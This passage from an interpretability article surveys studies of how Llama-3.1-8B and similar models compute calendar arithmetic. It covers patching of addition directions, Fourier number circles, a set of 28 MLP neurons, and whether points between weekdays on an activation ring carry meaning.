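A better test is whether the activation after layer 18 represents a month or an ordinary sum. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so they are the same point on a circle of twelve months, although they are different numbers in ordinary addition.

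Feucht and colleagues took the answer directions from a prompt about months and patched them into a prompt such as "a+b=". When the source prompt was "six months after August", the model tended to output 14 (8 + 6). Source prompts with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though the answer to both is March. The patch never made the model output a month.

Over 60% of these replacements gave the expected sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the extra hundred appears because questions about months never need a hundreds digit, so the patch doesn't specify one.

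The model often computed the right sum even when it gave the wrong month. For questions it answered incorrectly, such as which month is twenty months after October, patching recovered the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of interventions. Many wrap-around errors therefore seem to arise after the addition, when the model converts the sum to a month.

Patching also worked in the other direction. When Feucht and colleagues moved the answer directions from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". At layer 18, this gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, it worked about as often as the model answers correctly without patching. The source prompt contains no month, so the later layers must be able to convert a plain number into one.

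Weekdays fit this account less neatly because they have no agreed numbering. If Monday is 1, three days after Friday is 5 + 3 = 8, but patching that question into an addition prompt tended to give 12. Other sums were also too high by 4, and Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this. In a later experiment, the results were most consistent when the researchers counted Saturday as 0. They are confident that the model uses addition for weekdays, but they don't claim to know which number it assigns to each day.

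### Circles for numbers

Llama-3.1-8B appears to add using circles that represent numbers rather than months. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found such circles in GPT-J. A circle with period 10 puts 4, 14 and 24 at the same angle, so it encodes the last digit. A circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. Neither circle encodes a number's size, but *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* also reports a component that increases roughly linearly with the number from 0 to 99. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add by applying the clock algorithm to this helix.

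Levy and Geva's *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports a separate circle for each decimal digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Moving a digit halfway around its circle often changed the model's number accordingly. Nikankin and colleagues argue that models do arithmetic using many heuristics in specific neurons rather than a single algorithm.

The sine and cosine for one period make up a Fourier feature. For 6 + 8, the angles add up as follows:

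| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Angle of the sum | Numbers up to 24 at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4, 14, 24 |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14 |

The period-20 circle is enough to identify 14 here, but neighbouring numbers are only 18 degrees apart on it. The period-2 circle helps to rule out 13 and 15 because it places neighbouring numbers 180 degrees apart. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons that track whether a sum is even or odd, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the right answer.

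None of these periods matches the calendar. To find the month twelve months after August, the model computes 8 + 12 = 20. On the period-10 circle, 8 is at 288 degrees and 20 is at 0 degrees, so adding a full year doesn't return to the same point. The model gets August only when it converts 20 to a month.

To test whether the model uses these features for months, Feucht and colleagues fitted sines and cosines with periods from 1 to 150 on addition prompts alone. The best-fitting periods included 2, 5, 10 and 20, and the same directions showed circular patterns when applied to questions about months, weekdays and hours. They then set the angles to those of a different sum. Changing a sum from 7 to 6, for example, should change the answer from "July" to "June".

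On average this moved the answers to the intended month, but only when the researchers enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. It also largely failed for some questions, such as which month is three months after January. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, the company where many of the researchers work, calls their account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The patching experiments are stronger evidence because they used activations of natural size.

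### The 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. They chose the neurons whose output pointed most strongly along the answer directions for ordinary addition. By the same standard, they identified 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all among the 28.

Each neuron computes two numbers from the activation, passes one through a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by the other. It then adds a fixed vector, scaled by the product, to the residual stream. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one number depends mainly on the starting hour and the other mainly on the interval. For instance, one neuron's first number is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second is high when the interval is one, six or eleven hours. The formulas for adding angles contain products of this kind.

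The neurons fall into groups by period. The vectors from each group add up to a point near the correct angle on that group's circle, though no single neuron gives the sum. This may partly reconcile the clock algorithm with Nikankin's heuristics, since each neuron follows a narrow rule while the group adds angles.

Feucht and colleagues tested the neurons by setting their outputs to zero, and then by keeping them and zeroing the rest of the layer's MLP. The figures for days, months and hours cover intervals of up to one cycle:

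| Task | Unchanged model | 28 neurons off | Only the 28 neurons on | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons matter for all four tasks, but the model still does much better than chance without them, so other parts of it must also contribute to the answers.

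Because the tasks share neurons, the model needs one method of addition instead of four. *Assign and Add* (2026) found similar sharing in a small model trained on modular addition, which used the same MLP circuit whether the prompt gave the numbers directly or through variables. The result also fits the last-digit directions in Gould and colleagues' successor heads and the periods that Hu and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B.

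### Reading the month and adding to it

The two studies are compatible because they examined different stages of the computation. Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the day's token, mostly in early layers, before the model copies the information to the end of the prompt. Feucht and colleagues examined the last token around layer 18, where the model combines that information with the interval. The model can use the circle to identify the month as August and then treat August as 8. Moving August to October's place on the circle would make the model add 10 instead of 8, changing the answer as Engels and colleagues observed.

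Gupta and colleagues also read the 2026 result as a case where a model represents a concept in a circle without using that circle for the computation. At least for months, Llama-3.1-8B does not get from August to February by rotating the circle of months. It may still rotate the number circles. Adding six rotates the period-10 circle by 216 degrees, and this rotation is a linear map when the interval is fixed.

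The step that makes the relation cyclic is the least understood. Feucht and colleagues show that the model turns 14 into February, but they didn't study how. Llama-3.1-8B does poorly when asked directly for remainders after division by 7, 12 or 24, even with sums of the same size, so it probably doesn't use a general method for finding remainders. It could have learned separately that 13 goes with January and 14 with February, which would explain why it does worse with larger sums.

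The account may also not hold for other models. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B and warn against assuming that other models use the same mechanism. Engels and colleagues used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, so the two studies have no model in common. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) used similar prompts with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, which answered 86%, 59% and 77% of the weekday questions correctly. Those models would be suitable for testing whether a sum such as 14 appears as an intermediate step.

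Accuracy also depends on wording. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on months fell from 81% to 19% when the question was about a pregnant woman's due date. Switching off the 28 neurons lowered it further, to 13%, but this provides little evidence of how the model gets answers right, since it already failed most of these questions. The study also left out questions about the distance between two months and questions that count backwards, such as "four months before July". A rotation would count backwards by turning the other way, whereas a model that uses ordinary numbers to find the month four months before February would have to convert 2 − 4 = −2 into October.

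## Do the points between the days mean anything?

The points between the days probably don't mean anything in Llama-3.1-8B. The seven weekdays lie on a ring, but when experimenters move an early-layer activation around the ring, the model's output stays almost the same near each day and changes quickly between days.

The question arises from treating "the day after" as a rotation of 51.4 degrees. Two rotations of 25.7 degrees have the same effect, but one alone leads from a day to a point between two days. The step can also be halved without using such points, because "four days after", applied twice, means eight days after, which is the same weekday as the day after. (This doesn't work for months, because doubling a whole number never gives one more than a multiple of twelve.) A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday could represent a time, such as midnight, or uncertainty between the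 two days, or nothing.

### Early and late on Monday

Engels and colleagues noticed that the days in their plots sat at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. To look for intermediate points, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the weekday's activation at layer 30 of 32. The "very early" version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the "very late" version lay closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. Engels and colleagues concluded that the model can place intermediate times at the expected points on the circle.

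The paper only plots these shifts. It doesn't compare them with shifts caused by words unrelated to time, or test whether the model uses them to determine the time.

A separate experiment moved the activation to points all over the plane of the circle, at 100 different angles, and recorded the model's top answer. The answer depended on the angle. But a top answer is always a single day, so even a gradual change would appear as a jump.

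### Smooth steering near the output

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, measured the whole output distribution instead. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a set of 49 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the activation after layer 28 of 32 at the last token, just before the model answers. They averaged the activations for each of the seven answers and fitted a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve, through the seven averages. They fitted a second closed curve through the model's average output probabilities for each answer.

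They then steered the model from each day to each of the others in 50 small steps, averaging the results over 16 prompts. Along the curve, the model's probability moved through the days in order, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along a straight line between the same two days, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The outputs also strayed less from the curve of normal outputs when steering followed the curve (a score of 0.34) than when it followed a straight line (0.93).

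The shape of the path may not explain all of that difference. When following the curve, Wurgaft and colleagues changed only the 64 main components of the prompt's activation, whereas in the straight-line version they replaced the whole activation.

The curve of normal outputs is also partly a guess, because only its seven fixed points come from the model's behaviour. Between Monday and Tuesday, the curve consists of distributions that split the probability between those two days. A smooth path through them means the odds change gradually, which doesn't require the model to have a concept of anything between the days.

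Some quantities have a clear halfway value. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes steering a model's predictions between a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and one with a mean of 700. Halfway along the fitted curve, the predictions centred on 500 and kept roughly the right spread, but halfway along a straight line they spread out much too far. Weekdays are different because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday for a halfway point to represent.

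### Steering from layer 2

Gupta and colleagues asked whether the smoothness would survive if most of the model still had to process the steered activation. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, with 20 sentences that suit any day, such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Like Wurgaft and colleagues, they fitted a periodic spline through the seven average activations, but they took these at the weekday's own token after layer 2. If a is the activation in the original sentence, c the average for the day it names and σ(u) a point on the curve, the steered activation is

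a + σ(u) − c

As u increases from 0 to 1, σ(u) goes once around the ring. Gupta and colleagues moved σ(u) in equal steps and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. This difference in speed grew from layer to layer, so it doesn't come only from the final conversion into words. When they steered at layer 28 instead, the change was smoother.

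They also measured the model's sensitivity at each point directly, using the Jacobian, a matrix J that gives how much each number in the late activation changes in response to a slight change in each number in the early activation. If the early activation is changed by a small amount δ, the late activation changes by about Jδ. The Frobenius norm of J, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, summarises the response to small changes in every direction.

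On a map of the ring and the area around it, this norm had seven minima, one at each day. The regions of low sensitivity also stretched inwards and outwards from the days like the spokes of a wheel. The table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days:

| Model | All directions (Frobenius norm) | Along the ring | Towards or away from the centre | Random direction off the ring |
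|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.12 | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The effect is large for movement along the ring, which would have to be gradual if the ring were a continuous scale. The overall norm differs by only 12% in Llama-3.1-8B and hardly at all in GPT-2 XL.

Gupta and colleagues take low sensitivity as a sign that an activation is of a kind the model normally produces. They base this on earlier work by Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), which moved activations in a straight line from one prompt's value to another's. When the prompts were dissimilar, the output barely changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then barely changed again. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training. *Evaluating Synthetic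 Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations, built from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, lacked the surrounding region of low sensitivity found around real ones.

But researchers don't know what causes these flat regions, and Gupta and colleagues accept that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations. The staircase in the output is easier to interpret because it directly shows that equal steps around the ring have very unequal effects.

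The staircase could appear simply because the vocabulary has seven separate words for the days. To check, Gupta and colleagues removed the weekday names from the possible outputs and recalculated the probabilities. The effect shrank, but the seven peaks remained.

A ring of weekdays would pass some tests for a good representation even if the points between the days had no meaning of their own. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover concepts from activations, requires points sampled from a fitted curve to produce only valid examples of the concept and to cover all its values. If a model treats every point on the ring as the nearest day, the samples meet both requirements.

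### Time, uncertainty and ordinary text

If the points between the days on the ring mean something, some text should produce activations there. Gupta and colleagues tried three kinds of text on Llama-3.1-8B.

The first was time of day. The test sentences had the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock hours. Early times shifted the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found in Mistral. The shifts were at most 6.30 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If each day's share of the ring ran from midnight to midnight, the earliest and latest hours should lie 22 to 30 degrees from the middle of that share. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

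The model does store the hour, but almost entirely outside the plane of the ring, which contained only 0.2% of the variation between hours. To find out which part the model uses, Gupta and colleagues gave it sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and averaged the hours it predicted. Moving the weekday's activation halfway to the next or previous day changed that average by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it equally far in the direction that separates "late" from "early" outside the ring changed the average by 1.1 hours one way and 1.8 hours the other.

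The second candidate was uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days, and read the activation at the full stop. As the preference weakened, the activations moved along one day's spoke towards the centre of the ring. At an even split, they were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence expressed certainty. As the preference shifted to the other day, most of them moved back outwards along that day's spoke.

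This arrangement avoids a confusion that simple averaging would create. On a regular circle, the average of Monday's and Wednesday's vectors points exactly towards Tuesday, at 62% of the normal length, so uncertainty between Monday and Wednesday would look like a weak Tuesday. The evidence is clearest for days two or three apart. A half-step would fall between adjacent days, but in the five other wordings that Gupta and colleagues tried, the spokes of adjacent days were too close for the two groups to separate cleanly.

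For the third test, they used FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and the passages ending in a weekday that they had rewritten with each of the other six days. At first, the gaps between the days seemed well filled, because activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

Most of the scatter came from the surrounding text, which shifted all seven days together. Subtracting the average activation across a passage's seven versions removes this shift but would leave any rotation of the ring in place. After this subtraction, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the activations formed seven separate clusters. The surrounding text therefore shifts the whole ring but hardly rotates it.

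### Why the two steering studies disagree

The most likely reason is the layer at which the experimenters steered. After layer 28, only four layers remain, and they turn the activation into word scores fairly directly, so a smooth path through the activations will give smooth scores whether or not the earlier layers treat the days as separate states. After steering at layer 2, the later layers can still suppress small differences near a day and amplify those between days. Janiak and colleagues saw the same tendency in a different model, Qwen2-1.5B, where moving the activation at layer 7 gave a smoother change than moving it at layer 1, though still with a clear jump.

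The prompts also differed. A calendar question has a weekday as its answer, and the seven weekday names received 74% of the probability at the answer position, compared with 2% at the end of Gupta's sentences. Gupta and colleagues avoided such questions in their main experiments because they might force the model to behave as if the days were discrete. When they repeated the test with Wurgaft's questions, steering at the weekday's token at layer 2 again produced steps, while steering at the answer position was smooth. The choice of prompt therefore can't explain the disagreement by itself.

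The effect of the steered token's position still can't be separated from the effect of the layer, because no single token can be steered successfully at both depths. At layer 2, the answer position doesn't yet contain the day, and by layer 22, changing the weekday's token no longer affects the answer. The two rings also represent different things, since the layer 2 ring holds the day named in the question and the layer 22 ring holds the day the model is about to give.

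Neither study provides much evidence about concepts with a continuous range. Gupta and colleagues suggest that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven, and they leave concepts such as colour for later work. Their result also concerns one particular curve, and another path from Monday to Tuesday might pass through activations where the model's behaviour changes more gradually.

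### A closed curve always returns

Steering once around a fitted ring brings the model back to its original answer, but this is no evidence that the model represents a cycle. A periodic spline satisfies

σ(u + 1) = σ(u)

because the fitting procedure joins its ends. After a full turn, Gupta's formula adds σ(u + 1) − σ(u), which is zero, to the activation from which the turn began. The closure error is zero for any seven points, including the activations for seven unrelated nouns. Wurgaft and colleagues used periodic splines for days and months but open ones for letters and ages, so the decision to close the curve came from their knowledge of the calendar.

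The same choice affects the correlation of 0.99 they report between distances along the curve of weekday activations and distances along the curve of outputs. Both curves run through the days in the same order and are closed by design, so much of that correlation would appear even if the model did nothing special between Sunday and Monday. The correlation was even higher for letters and ages, where both curves are open.

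Activations can also form a loop when the concept isn't cyclic. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, with a wall at one end and a goal at the other. The car's position runs along a line, but the activations formed a loop because the two visually distinctive ends had similar activations.

The seven average activations are better evidence for a weekly cycle than a curve drawn through them, because the gap between Sunday and Monday is similar to the gaps between the other consecutive days.
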